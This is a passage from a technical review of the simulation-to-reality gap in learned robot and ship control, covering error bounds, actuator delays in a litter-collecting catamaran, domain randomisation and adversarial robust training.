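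Doubling the effective horizon, the number of steps that count, therefore roughly quadruples the bound for transition errors. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also notes that the bound for reward errors grows only in proportion to the horizon. If every reward were wrong by 0.01 and the transitions were perfect, the gap could be no more than 1.

The lemma counts some errors more than once, because it lets the two environments part ways again at every step even after they have already done so. If $\epsilon_T$ is above about 0.02, the bound exceeds 100 and becomes useless. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the probability the two environments still share. After $t$ steps this is at least $(1 - \epsilon_T/2)^t$, or 61% after 100 steps in the example. That leads to a bound that nobody can improve without further assumptions:

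$$G(\pi) \le \frac{\gamma p + (1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_R}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma p)}$$

Here $p$, which is half of $\epsilon_T$, is the highest probability that the two environments diverge at a single step. The same inputs give a bound of 33.1 instead of 49.5. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses a cruder version for tasks of $H$ steps, which limits the difference between the two distributions of final states to $H$ times the error per step, capped at 1. With an error of 0.005 per step, it allows a difference of 0.5 after 100 steps, while Lobel and Parr's method allows 0.39.

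Lobel and Parr prove that their bound is exact by constructing a case that reaches it. In one environment, a controller receives a reward of 1 on every step forever. In the other, each step also carries a 0.5% chance of entering a permanent state with no reward. The controller's value is 100 in the first environment and 66.9 in the second. A ship that never sinks in the simulator but has a one in 200 chance of sinking at each step in reality would fit this description, and feedback could not help because no action can recover a sunken ship.

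The same bound limits the harm done by training on the wrong model. Write $\pi^*$ for the best controller in reality and $\pi_{\text{sim}}$ for the best in simulation. The real loss of $\pi_{\text{sim}}$ splits into three parts:

$$L(\pi_{\text{sim}}) = \big[J(\pi^*, \xi_{\text{real}}) - J(\pi^*, \xi_{\text{nom}})\big] + \big[J(\pi^*, \xi_{\text{nom}}) - J(\pi_{\text{sim}}, \xi_{\text{nom}})\big] + \big[J(\pi_{\text{sim}}, \xi_{\text{nom}}) - J(\pi_{\text{sim}}, \xi_{\text{real}})\big]$$

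The middle part can't be positive, because $\pi_{\text{sim}}$ has the highest score in the simulator. The first part is how much the simulator underrates the controller the designer should have chosen, and the last is how much it overrates the one chosen instead. Neither can exceed the bound, so the loss is at most twice the bound, or 66.2 in the example. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes Lobel and Parr's result as a sign that closer analysis will do little more to reduce the effect of the horizon, and that any improvement has to come from how people train simulators.

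These bounds have a serious weakness for a ship, because the L1 norm measures only whether two environments assign the same probabilities to the same states, not how far apart the states are. If a simulated ship without noise ends a step one millimetre from where the real one would be, the two next-state distributions don't overlap, and $\epsilon_T$ takes its maximum value of 2, just as it would if the real ship had sunk. The best bound is then 99 out of 100.

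Measuring distance instead shows what feedback can do. Lobel and Parr mention earlier work along these lines by Asadi and colleagues. Suppose that the model's error pushes the ship off its simulated course by a distance $\delta$ on every step, and that the controller and the ship together multiply any existing deviation by a factor $\lambda$ per step. After $t$ steps, the deviation is at most

$$\delta\,(1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots + \lambda^{t-1})$$

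With a $\delta$ of 1 cm, the outcome depends almost entirely on $\lambda$:

| Factor per step ($\lambda$) | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 cm | 10 cm |
| 1.0 | 10 cm | 1 m |
| 1.1 | 16 cm | 1.4 km |

A controller that removes a tenth of the deviation at each step never strays more than 10 cm, however long the voyage. This works only if its instruments can measure the deviation, the correction takes effect soon enough, and the engine or rudder has force to spare. The barge's engine had no force to spare because it was already at full reverse.

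Kadian and colleagues' robot shows the difference between accumulating errors and correcting them, although the errors were in its estimate of its position, not in its steering. The estimate was off by about 40 cm on average when the robot added up wheel rotations and motion-sensor readings. When it matched laser measurements to its surroundings, the error was about 7 cm and did not grow on longer journeys.

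### Many environments fit the same evidence

A simulator has one mass and one drag coefficient, but what a designer knows about a ship usually fits many combinations. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) show that not knowing which combination is right makes the controller's problem partially observable, even if its instruments are perfect. They call their model of this problem the epistemic POMDP, where "epistemic" refers to a lack of knowledge. Each episode takes place in a single environment, drawn at random from all those that fit the evidence, with more likely ones drawn more often. The controller observes the state but not which environment it is in.

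If the probabilities correctly describe the designer's uncertainty, a controller's average score in this problem is also its expected score in the real environment:

$$\mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J(\pi, M)\big]$$

where $D$ is the evidence and $M$ is a possible environment. The controller that maximises this average can look very different from one that is optimal in any single environment.

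Suppose every door in a robot's simulator opens with a push, but 20% of real doors open with a pull. The robot learns to push, and at a pull door it pushes forever, because the door looks the same after each failed attempt and the robot always responds to the same view with the same action. A robot with memory can push once and then pull if that fails, which averages 0.2 failed attempts per door. A robot without memory can still do reasonably well by choosing at random each time. Its best strategy is to push two times out of three, which averages 0.8 failed attempts. This follows from a rule that Ghosh and colleagues derived for this type of problem, which makes each action's probability proportional to the square root of the chance that it is right.

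Ghosh and colleagues ran a similar test with pictures of clothing. A program had to name the item and lost a point for each wrong guess, but could keep guessing until it was right. A program trained with a standard learning algorithm repeated the same wrong answer to an unfamiliar picture. Programs that guessed at random after one mistake, or worked down a list of the likeliest answers, did better on new pictures. All three did equally well on the training pictures, so there was no reason to prefer one based on its training score. Ghosh (2021), in an article also called *Why generalization in RL is difficult*, describes the same behaviour in mazes, where a program that runs into a wall may keep doing so indefinitely.

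The best controller may even take actions that would be a mistake in every possible environment if it knew which one it was in. A short burst of reverse thrust far from the quay wastes time if the controller already knows the barge's mass, whether the barge is empty or loaded. The burst is useful only to a controller that doesn't know the mass and can remember how the barge responded, so training on one known mass will never produce this behaviour.

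Adding randomness during training is not a general substitute. Lesy and colleagues suggested that SAC's random behaviour made it more robust to heavy ships. Ghosh and colleagues agree that such methods can help in some problems, but prove that they can do arbitrarily badly in others. A controller should act more randomly where it is less certain, but a standard bonus for randomness does not depend on what the designer knows.

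The clearest experimental result comes from a computer game in which a program had to find its way through mazes. With only 50 training mazes, a standard algorithm improved steadily on those 50 but got worse on new ones, eventually doing worse than the random behaviour it had started with. This supports the claim that more training can make a controller less useful elsewhere. It doesn't show how much performance ships or robots would lose, because the new mazes had different layouts but the same rules of movement. Uncertain dynamics also don't always cause the problem. If one controller is the best in every plausible environment, it doesn't matter which environment is real. This was nearly true of Chang and colleagues' underwater vehicle, because its payload barely changed the best action.

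### Optimal controllers with room for error

If optimisation itself were to blame, every controller optimised for one model would be fragile. The linear-quadratic regulator, a standard design in control engineering, is a counterexample. It applies to systems whose rate of change is a weighted sum of the present state and the control force, and it minimises a cost that adds up the squares of both. In one dimension, with a deviation $x$ and a control force $u$, the system is

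$$\dot{x} = a x + g u$$

where $\dot{x}$ is the rate at which $x$ changes, $a$ describes how the deviation behaves when left alone, and $g$ is the effectiveness of the control force. The nominal model has $g = 1$. If the cost at each moment is $q x^2 + r u^2$, the optimal controller is $u = -Kx$ with

$$K = a + \sqrt{a^2 + q/r}$$

Suppose that $a$ is positive, so the deviation grows unless the controller acts. The square root is then larger than $a$, so $K$ is larger than $2a$. The real deviation changes at the rate $(a - gK)x$ and shrinks whenever $g$ is greater than $a/K$, which is less than one half. Although the designer optimised the controller for exactly $g = 1$, it therefore remains stable if the control force has half or ten times its assumed effect.

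The same guarantee holds for systems with many dimensions. In *Control System Design*, Bernhardsson and Åström give the permitted range for the strength of the control as one half to infinity. They also give a phase margin of 60 degrees, so the response can lag by up to a sixth of a cycle before the system becomes unstable. These margins require a cost with no term that multiplies the state by the control force. Postlethwaite (2000) wrote in an email that the figures apply to controllers that act continuously, and that a digital controller approaches them as it samples more often.

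The guarantee also depends on measuring the full state. If the instruments show a ship's position but not its speed, the designer usually adds a Kalman filter, which uses the model to predict the state and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The filter is also optimal, given the model and the assumed noise, but *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that the combination of controller and filter has no guaranteed margins.

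Doyle proved it with an example that has two state variables, one control force and one measurement. The combined system can be stable only if the real effectiveness of the control satisfies

$$g < 1 + \frac{1}{\left(2+\sqrt{4+q}\right)\left(2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}\right)}$$

where $q$ is the weight on deviations in the cost and $\sigma$ is the strength of the random disturbances that the filter assumes. If both are 1, an actuator just 6% stronger than expected makes the system unstable. If both are 100, 0.7% is enough. Nothing about the controller's half of the design has become less optimal. But it now acts on an estimate calculated from the nominal model, so an error in the model distorts both the estimate and the effect of the response. Doyle's result rules out a guarantee, not a good margin in a particular design, and engineers can often recover most of the lost tolerance by changing the noise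 that the filter assumes.

Optimality alone therefore does not cause fragility. The regulator's cost function rises smoothly and does not reward operating close to failure, and its mathematics assumes unlimited thrust. The barge, by contrast, had a hard limit on thrust and a reward that favoured braking as late as possible. Even the regulator's wide margins guarantee only that the system eventually settles. A heavily loaded ship could overshoot its target before settling, and if the target were 2 m from a quay, it could hit the quay.

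## Which differences between simulation and reality cause failures?

A wrong mass caused the barge's collision, but a simulator can differ from reality in other ways. It can omit part of the machine, supply sensor readings that are too accurate or arrive too soon, leave out situations that arise in real use, or count as a success something that would fail in reality. In field trials with a small boat, a delay in the motors did more harm than extra weight, a very noisy camera, or the loss of almost a third of the thrust on one side.

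### Five kinds of difference

Aljalbout and colleagues sort the differences by whether they affect the robot's dynamics, perception, actuators (the motors and other devices that move it) or overall system design. *Physical AI* sorts them by which part of the simulation is wrong: the dynamics, the observations, the range of situations or the definition of success. The second scheme is more useful for tracing a fault because each part of the simulation has its own test. But its dynamics category combines wrong values with missing mechanisms, which need different repairs. Separating them gives five kinds of difference.

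The simplest difference is a wrong parameter value. A controller trained with the wrong mass or friction tends to overshoot or stop short. Measuring the real machine helps, but a measurement doesn't always determine each value. Suppose the simulated barge has 10% too much mass and 10% too much thrust. Its deceleration at full reverse is still 0.04 m/s², so it matches every stopping test of the real barge exactly. With 50 tonnes of cargo on board, though, the real barge needs 64.3 m to stop and the simulator predicts 63.0 m. *Physical AI* similarly warns that a robot's movements can look almost the same with quite different combinations of motor strength and payload.

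If a simulator leaves out a physical mechanism, it has no parameter for that mechanism to correct. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a battery, whose voltage drops when the motors draw a lot of power. The motors then produce less torque, so a robot that accelerates hard gets less force than in simulation. Weakening the simulated motors would match the hard accelerations but underestimate the gentle ones. Contact between objects causes similar errors. Some simulators let solid parts overlap slightly to simplify the calculation, so a part may slide into a tight hole where it would jam in reality. Adjusting other parameters can compensate for a missing mechanism under the test conditions, but trials at other speeds and loads tend to expose the error.

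Differences in sensing can make a robot carry out even a correct plan in the wrong place or at the wrong time. Depth cameras, for example, often return no reading from shiny surfaces. Late readings can be as harmful as wrong ones. If the barge is approaching the quay at 2 m/s and its position data are half a second old, it is 1 m closer than its instruments show, which is half of its 2 m margin.

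A controller may also meet situations that it never trained on, such as unfamiliar objects or starting positions. One mistake can lead to a state outside its experience, where the next mistake is more likely. *Physical AI* gives a known result for controllers that learn by imitating an expert. If the imitator errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations the expert visits, and each step can cost at most 1, then over $T$ steps its extra cost can be of the order of

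$$T^2\epsilon$$

With $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the imitator makes a mistake in about a tenth of the runs. If it never recovers, about 50 bad steps follow on average in those runs, or about 5 per run across all runs. If it recovered after a single bad step, the average across all runs would be only about 0.1.

Finally, the simulator's definition of success may be wrong. *Physical AI* describes a robot that inserts a part to the correct depth, which the simulator counts as a success, although the part would not stay in a real fixture. Better physics would not help, because the robot is already doing what its training rewarded. Similarly, a simulator that ends each episode when the barge stops 2 m from the quay would not show whether the barge drifts away before the crew can get lines ashore.

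Engineers can often tell these cases apart. They can send the same commands to the simulated and real machines and compare the movements, or put both in the same state and compare the sensor readings. They can also group failures by object or starting position to see whether they cluster in unfamiliar situations, and inspect supposed successes to see whether they are real. *Physical AI* gives the example of robots that stall while opening drawers in an office kitchen. The simulated robot approaches and grasps the handle as the real one does but opens the drawer easily, so the fault is probably in the simulated drawer. Pulling the real drawer with a force sensor reveals a soft-close damper and a catch that the simulator lacks.

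### A boat whose motors could not reverse quickly

*Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier, 2026) compares several of these differences on a single boat, a catamaran that collects floating litter in a frame between its hulls. The boat is 1.35 m long and weighs about 36 kg. It has one thruster on each hull and steers by running them at different strengths. A small neural network receives the distance and direction of the target, the boat's speed and rate of turn, and the network's own previous commands, and outputs a new command for each thruster, from full reverse to full ahead.

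The researchers measured how much force the thrusters produced at various fixed commands, but this test could not measure how quickly the force changed. A microcontroller with proprietary software sat between the controller and the motors. When the researchers recorded its output, they found that it limited how fast a command could change. Going from full reverse to full ahead took up to two seconds. They trained one controller with this rate limit in the simulator and another without it, keeping everything else the same.

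The researchers trained both controllers only in the Isaac Lab simulator, then tested them in Gazebo, a second simulator with separately written physics, and on open water. The researchers replaced the camera with software that calculated where a target would appear, so that the controllers had the same targets in both settings. Each of the 14 conditions had 15 targets, at distances of 3, 6 and 9 m and up to 30° to either side, which made 210 simulated trials and 210 matching trials on water. A trial succeeded if the centre of the boat passed within 15 cm of the target on the first approach.

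| Condition | Success in simulation | Success on water | Effort per metre on water | Excess rotation on water (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 100% | 100% | 32.9 | 0.18 |
| Position data 100 ms late | 100% | 100% | 32.9 | 0.21 |
| 5.2 kg payload, 20 cm off centre | 100% | 100% | 42.1 | 0.25 |
| Severe image noise | 100% | 100% | 33.6 | 0.36 |
| 30% thrust loss on the right | 100% | 100% | 40.2 | 0.23 |
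| 50% thrust loss on the right | 100% | 93% | 53.1 | 0.32 |
| Payload, severe noise and 30% thrust loss | 100% | 100% | 54.9 | 0.63 |
| Trained without the rate limit | 93% | 73% | 64.4 | 2.15 |
| Trained without the rate limit, position data 100 ms late | 67% | 60% | 64.0 | 2.06 |

Excess rotation is how far a boat turned beyond what it needed to face the target. The effort figure is the sum of the thruster commands, used as a proxy for energy use, which the researchers did not measure directly. The paper's text gives the thrust loss in one condition as 30%, but its results table labels the same condition 20%.

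Without disturbances, the controller trained with the rate limit hit every target in simulation and on water. The one trained without it turned back and forth on its way to the target. Its excess rotation was about eleven times the other controller's in simulation and twelve times on water, and it used almost twice the effort. It also had ten of the eleven misses in the 210 trials on water and all six misses in simulation.

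With only 15 targets per condition, some of the differences could be chance. The rates of 93% and 73% correspond to 14 and 11 hits, and a gap at least that large would occur about a third of the time even if simulation and water were equally difficult. The difference between the two controllers is more convincing. Across the trials with and without late position data, the controller trained without the rate limit missed ten of 30 targets on water, while the other missed none. If the two were equally good and every trial were independent, a result this one-sided would occur about once in 1,250 experiments. The comparison used only one trained controller of each version, although five training runs with the rate limit had given similar results.

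### What the gap measures

Batista and colleagues define the sim-to-real gap trial by trial. For any measure, such as success or excess rotation, let $S_i$ be the result of trial $i$ in simulation and $R_i$ the result of the matching trial on water. With $n$ pairs of trials, the gap is

$$\frac{|S_1 - R_1| + |S_2 - R_2| + \dots + |S_n - R_n|}{n}$$ Taking the difference within each pair before averaging prevents a target that was easier in simulation from cancelling out one that was easier on water.

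The gaps in their results are cruder, however, because each is the difference between the two averages. For the controller trained without the rate limit, the published gap in success is 0.93 − 0.73 = 0.20. The formula would give anything from 0.20 to 0.33, depending on whether the boat missed the same targets in both settings. With late position data as well, the published gap is only 0.07, but the formula could give as much as 0.73, since the five targets missed in simulation and the six missed on water may all have been different.

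The controller trained without the rate limit is also a real example of a small gap between simulation and reality alongside a large loss in performance. Its excess rotation differed by only 0.07 radians between Gazebo and the water, because it turned far too much in both. Gazebo had the rate limit switched on, so it reproduced this behaviour well. Leaving the limit out of training reduced performance on water, where this controller hit 73% of targets and the one trained with the limit hit all of them.

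### Why a slow motor makes a boat swing

A boat turning towards a target has to start pushing the other way before it reaches the right heading. Suppose its thrusters take two seconds to change, at a steady rate, from full push one way to full push the other. For the first second after the order, they still push the original way, so the boat turns faster. During the next second, they only cancel the speed added in the first. Without drag from the water, the boat would be turning just as fast after two seconds as it was when the controller gave the order.

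A controller trained with instant reversal therefore orders the reversal too late, and the boat swings past the target heading. When the boat turns back, the controller is late again. The thrusters work hard throughout, and the boat may still be pointing the wrong way when it reaches the target.

A simple equation shows when such swings die out. Let $e$ be the error in the boat's heading. The controller makes the boat turn back at a rate proportional to the error, but the effect arrives $\tau$ seconds late:

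$$\frac{de(t)}{dt} = -K\,e(t-\tau)$$

The constant $K$ measures how strongly the controller responds. If $K$ is 1 per second, a steady error of 10° makes the boat turn back at 10° per second. If $K\tau$ is below $1/\mathrm{e}$ (about 0.37), the boat settles on the right heading without overshooting. If $K\tau$ is between $1/\mathrm{e}$ and $\pi/2$ (about 1.57), the boat swings from side to side, but the swings shrink. Above $\pi/2$, the swings grow until the thrusters reach full power.

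This also explains how a harmless delay can become harmful when combined with another. With $K$ at 1 per second, a delay of 0.1 s has no visible effect by itself. But if the motors already add 1.5 s, the total becomes 1.6 s and the swings grow instead of shrinking. Batista and colleagues observed a similar pattern. Position data that arrived 100 ms late made no difference to the controller trained with the rate limit, but the one trained without it missed two more targets on water and four more in simulation. They did not estimate $K$ or $\tau$ for their boat, so the equation accounts for the pattern but does not predict the number of misses.

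Under a rate limit, unlike a fixed delay, large changes take longer than small ones. On this boat, a change of a tenth of the full range takes only about 0.2 s, so gentle corrections are almost unaffected. A controller that keeps switching between extremes has the full delay each time, and the resulting swings lead to more large reversals. Training with the limit gives a controller the chance to learn to reverse earlier or more gently, provided the simulator keeps track of commands that have not yet taken full effect, either in its description of the boat's state or in a record of recent commands.

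### Why the other disturbances did less harm

The 5.2 kg payload added about 15% to the catamaran's mass, whereas an extra 4% was enough to use up the barge's whole margin. The catamaran could tolerate more because it only had to pass over a point, not stop before one. The extra weight and drag made it work harder, but feedback had time to keep it on course. The simulator underestimated this extra effort. With a payload, 10% less thrust on one side and slight image noise, the effort per metre was 38.6 in simulation and 45.6 on water, the largest gap in effort of the 14 conditions. Batista and colleagues attribute the mismatch in the payload trials to drag and shifts in weight that their model did not fully capture. Such an error would matter for battery life even though the boat hit every target.

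The severe image noise shifted the apparent position of a target by up to 50 pixels, five times the largest error seen in the field data. But the same image error causes a smaller position error as the boat approaches. With more typical errors in the image and the camera's tilt, a target 6 m away could appear about 1 m from its true position, while at 2 m the error was under 10 cm. The noise also changed twice a second, so one bad reading did not affect the boat for long.

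The system's real camera also had a delay of about 250 ms, the time it took to capture and process an image. The software compensated by recording when the camera took each image, working out the target's fixed position on the water, and recalculating the target's direction from the boat's latest position. The delay then caused little trouble as long as the target stayed still.

The controller trained with the rate limit missed only one target on water, in a test that halved the right thruster's command strength. The boat had to turn sharply to the right, but the weakened thruster could push backwards with no more than 1 N. The controller held the thruster at that limit, and the boat still went wide. As with the barge, there was no spare force for feedback to use, but the boat, unlike the barge, could turn round and reach the target on another attempt.

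These results support Batista and colleagues' conclusion that the actuator model mattered most for their boat, but the comparison was uneven. The missing rate limit introduced a delay of up to two seconds, whereas the position data was 100 ms late. Both controllers had also trained with small random changes in balance, thrust and sensor noise, so they had already been exposed to several of the disturbances they later tolerated. The researchers warn that the same priorities may not apply to other tasks.

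Failure also had minor consequences in these trials, which involved one small boat on open water without obstacles. Missing a target is much less serious than hitting a quay. Some misses might even have counted as catches, because the frame could collect litter up to 30 cm from the boat's centre. The controller without the rate limit passed 12 cm from the target on average, or 15 cm when its position data were late.

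Another problem appeared when the researchers used the real camera to look for floating bottles. The boat had collected all 100 stationary targets in simulation, but on water it collected 35 of 40 bottles by itself. The researchers had to take over for the other five after the wind pushed those bottles outside the permitted area. The hand-written rule for choosing the next target did not keep track of bottles outside the camera's view or allow for drift, so a more accurate motor model would not have fixed the problem.

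### Do actuators matter most on other machines?

Kevin Chang found a different ranking in a 2025 thesis on underwater docking. The task was almost the same as in the docking study described earlier, and all the tests were again in simulation. Chang tested a controller trained without disturbances against five disturbances, one at a time. It missed its target position by about 40 cm in three cases: with a 5 kg payload mounted 30 cm behind the centre, with the centre of buoyancy (the point through which the water's upward force acts) shifted by 15 cm, and with one thruster switched off. Waves and currents had little effect.

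Slower thrusters also made little difference, although the thesis describes actuator delay as an important part of the gap throughout robotics. The delay was probably too short to matter much. The thrusters followed each command gradually, with a time constant that rose from 0.05 s in training to 0.15 s in the test. Even the slower ones completed 95% of a change in about 0.45 s, while the catamaran's took up to two seconds to reverse. The docking controller had also trained with some lag. When Chang combined the slower thrusters with all the other disturbances, every controller's heading swung back and forth, and Chang suggested the delay as a possible cause.

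The payload result is less certain, because in the earlier docking study by Chang and colleagues, even a 7 kg payload at the same distance from the centre had only a small effect on the vehicle's position. That simulation used thrusters that responded instantly and different training settings, but neither paper explains why the results disagree. Actuators did matter for docking, since a switched-off thruster is also an actuator problem, but lost thrust mattered more than delay. For the catamaran, delay mattered more. The catamaran only had to pass over a point, whereas the underwater vehicle had to reach and hold both a position and a heading, which may have made lost thrust harder to compensate for.

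*Physical AI* reports that motor models were central to an early success with legged robots by Hwangbo and colleagues in 2019. They trained a neural network to predict the torque a motor would deliver from the commanded position and its recent history. Walking controllers trained in simulations that combine such models with varied dynamics now routinely work on real robots without further training. This shows that a good motor model is useful, but not how much of the success is due to it.

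*Physical AI* also describes ASAP, a method for humanoid robots that records how the real robot's movements differ from the simulated ones and trains a network to correct each action in the simulator. In tests between two simulators and on a real humanoid, the robots followed fast movements more accurately with this method than with fitted parameters or a learned correction to the dynamics. Errors in the motors could explain this result, but so could errors elsewhere, such as in the contact between a foot and the floor, because changing an action can compensate for those too.

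Contact is often the harder problem for robots that handle objects. *Physical AI* reports that, in a study of robots that push objects using camera images, making the physics more accurate helped more than making the images more realistic. The monograph suggests judging a simulator by whether it reproduces the events that change the correct action, such as a grasp that slips or a part that jams. The catamaran's rate limit was important for the same reason, as it changed when the controller had to reverse the thrusters.

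## Does training on a range of simulated dynamics solve the problem?

A designer who doesn't know how much the barge will weigh can train its controller on many simulated barges instead of one. The simulator picks a random mass for each training episode. This method, called domain randomisation, has produced controllers that work on real robots where controllers trained on a single model failed. But it prepares the controller only for cargoes within the range the designer chose, and it makes every approach slower, even when the barge is empty.

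### What to optimise over a range

Domain randomisation looks for the controller with the best average return:

$$\pi_{\text{avg}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\big[J(\pi, \xi)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the distribution from which the simulator draws the dynamics $\xi$. Robust control instead looks for the controller whose worst return is best:

$$\pi_{\text{worst}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\xi \in \mathcal{U}} J(\pi, \xi)$$

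The uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ contains all the dynamics that the designer wants to guard against, however unlikely they are. A controller that does very well with 95% of cargoes and crashes with the rest may have a higher average score than one that copes with all of them. The worst-case score depends only on the dynamics in $\mathcal{U}$ that the controller handles worst.

Conditional value at risk, a measure that comes from finance, lies between the two. It is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases:

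$$\mathbb{E}\big[J \mid J \le Q_\alpha(J)\big]$$

where $Q_\alpha(J)$ is the return that separates the worst fraction from the rest. With $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case. The ball-balancing controller that Muratore and colleagues trained on the hardest of many simulations followed this approach.

Minimax regret compares the controller with what was achievable. For each possible $\xi$, the regret is the return of the best controller for those dynamics minus the return of the controller under test, and the designer minimises the largest regret in the set:

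$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{\xi \in \mathcal{U}} \Big[\max_{\pi'} J(\pi', \xi) - J(\pi, \xi)\Big]$$

### The barge with a range of cargoes

Suppose again that every mass ratio $k$ between 1 and 1.5 is equally likely. Let $b$ be the braking distance, in metres, that a controller allows beyond the 50 m an empty barge needs. If the penalty is $c$ for each extra metre and $C$ for a collision, the earlier rule for the best margin shows that minimising the average penalty gives $b = 25$ when $C$ is greater than $25c$, the penalty for a 12.5-second delay, and $b = 0$ otherwise. Any sensible penalty for hitting a quay is larger than that. The controller trained on the full range of masses therefore brakes from 75 m and never hits the quay with any cargo in that range, whereas the controller trained on one mass braked from 52 m and collided 92% of the time.

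A designer who rules out collisions entirely will always keep the 25 m. One who assigns a collision the penalty $C$ and optimises the worst case has the same threshold as one who optimises the average. The worst-case penalty is $C$ with no extra distance and $25c$ with 25 m, so keeping the 25 m is better only when $C$ exceeds $25c$. Any distance in between has a higher worst-case penalty than no extra distance, because the heaviest barge still collides and the approach also takes longer.

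The choice of objective makes a difference when heavy cargoes are rarer than light ones. Suppose the probability of needing more than $b$ extra metres is $(1 - b/25)^2$, and a collision is as bad as a 50-second delay, so $C = 100c$. The best distances are then:

| Objective | Extra braking distance | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 21.9 m | 1 in 64 approaches |
| Average over the worst tenth | 24.7 m | 1 in 6,400 approaches |
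| Worst case | 25 m | none |
| Minimax regret | 25 m | none |

Optimizing for the average allows one collision in every 64 approaches in exchange for saving about a second and a half per approach. Nobody who wanted a safe ferry would accept that, but it follows from the penalty set for a collision, and a higher penalty would make collisions rarer.

Worst-case design has a stranger weakness. Suppose that the controller takes over only 80 m from the quay and that $k$ can be as high as 1.8. The heaviest barge needs 90 m, so it will collide whatever the controller does. Its score is $-cb - C$, which is highest when $b$ is zero. A controller that maximises the worst return therefore gives up all its extra distance and hits the quay with lighter cargoes that it could have stopped. Minimax regret avoids this. The heaviest barge adds little regret because no controller could have saved it, and the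 best choice is to brake at once, which stops every barge with $k$ up to 1.6. (A penalty that rose with the speed of impact would also give the worst-case controller a reason to brake.)

None of the four objectives protects against a cargo outside the range. If the controller brakes from 75 m and the real barge has $k = 1.6$, it needs 80 m and strikes the quay at

$$\sqrt{2^2 - 2 \times 0.025 \times 75} = 0.5 \text{ m/s}$$

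### A robot arm that pushed a puck

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) ran an early test of randomised dynamics on real hardware in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*. A robot arm with seven joints had to push a puck to within 7 cm of a target on a table. The simulator varied 95 parameters. The mass of each part of the arm ranged from a quarter to four times its default, and the damping of each joint from a fifth to twenty times its default. The puck's mass ranged from 100 to 400 g, while the real puck weighed about 200 g. Most parameters stayed fixed for an episode, but the sensor noise and the time between actions, which stood in for delays in the arm's response, varied from step to step.

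The researchers barely calibrated the simulator. When they sent the same commands to the simulated and real arms, the joints followed noticeably different paths. They trained each controller entirely in simulation, on about 100 million samples, and then put it in charge of the real arm:

| Controller | Success on the real arm | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| No randomisation, no memory | 0% | 10 |
| Randomised, no memory | 67% | 12 |
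| Randomised, sees the last eight states and actions | 70% | 20 |
| Randomised, learned memory | 89% | 28 |
| Learned memory, arm masses fixed | 64% | 22 |
| Learned memory, puck friction fixed | 48% | 27 |
| Learned memory, time between actions fixed | 29% | 17 |
| Learned memory, no sensor noise | 25% | 12 |

The first two rows are the fair test of randomisation, because those controllers had the same design. The controller trained without randomisation failed all ten trials, while the one trained with it succeeded in eight of twelve. If randomisation had made no difference and the trials were independent, a result this one-sided would occur about once in 650 experiments. The success rate then rose from 67% to 89% when the controller was given a memory, which let it infer the dynamics from how the puck and the arm had responded.

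The last four rows show that the choice of what to vary mattered a lot. Leaving out the random timing or the sensor noise hurt performance more than holding the arm's masses constant. Similarly, a slow motor hurt the performance of Batista and colleagues' catamaran more than extra weight did. These groups are small, though, so the difference between 25% and 29% is not meaningful.

Peng and colleagues also stuck a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, which lowered the friction and changed how the puck slid. The controller with memory still succeeded 91% of the time. The 95 parameters did not include a crumpling packet, so training on a broad range can give some protection against a change that nobody simulated. However, the task was forgiving, because a puck that slid past its target stayed on the table, where the arm could push it back.

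### Training against an adversary

Drawing simulated dynamics at random wastes training on easy cases. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) replaces random draws with a second learning program, the adversary, whose reward is the negative of the controller's. The adversary pushes the simulated machine at chosen points, such as a walking robot's feet. Training improves the controller while the adversary stays fixed, then improves the adversary while the controller stays fixed, and repeats. If the adversary never changed, the controller could learn to withstand only that one pattern of pushes.

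The method is based on the idea that an error in the model acts like an extra force. For example, when the barge is 30% overweight, a full reverse thrust of 7,000 N slows it only as much as 5,385 N would slow an empty barge. An adversary that pushes an empty barge towards the quay with 1,615 N during full reverse has the same effect. Pinto and colleagues argued that no designer can list every parameter that might be wrong, but a force can stand in for many errors at once.

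The substitution is imperfect. At half thrust, 30% of extra mass has the same effect on the barge as losing about 808 N of braking force, but the adversary can still push with 1,615 N, which makes the barge behave as if it were 86% overweight. The adversary's strength therefore matters much as $\alpha$ does in conditional value at risk, and Pinto and colleagues note that too much strength makes learning unstable or the task impossible. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) adds that the adversary can learn faster than the controller and so push too aggressively even when the task is possible.

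Pinto and colleagues tested training against an adversary only in simulation, on five tasks that included a two-legged walker and a pole balanced on a cart. They trained 50 controllers for each task with standard masses and friction, then tested them with different values. Controllers that had trained against an adversary generally kept more of their score. They also lost little or no performance under the original conditions. The best walker scored 5,854, compared with 5,418 for ordinary training, and the best one-legged hopper scored 3,590, compared with 3,614.

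A later comparison was much less favourable. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) compared several methods on eleven versions of similar simulated tasks, varying friction, mass and sometimes a third parameter. It scaled the scores so that ordinary training gets 0 and a method by Tanabe and colleagues gets 1. In that method, the adversary chooses the physical parameters instead of pushing.

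| Method | Worst-case score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary that pushes (Pinto and colleagues) | 0.0 | −1.71 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.70 | 1.21 |
| Adversary that chooses parameters | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| Incremental worst-case search | 1.88 | 3.01 |

The third method averages 0.45 in the last column because it did worse than ordinary training on some tasks. Domain randomisation optimises the average, yet it had a better worst-case score than the pushing adversary on ten of the eleven tasks. Training for the worst case therefore doesn't guarantee a better worst-case score. Pushing may still help against unexpected forces, since the test instead varied mass and friction, which domain randomisation had trained on and the pushing adversary had not.

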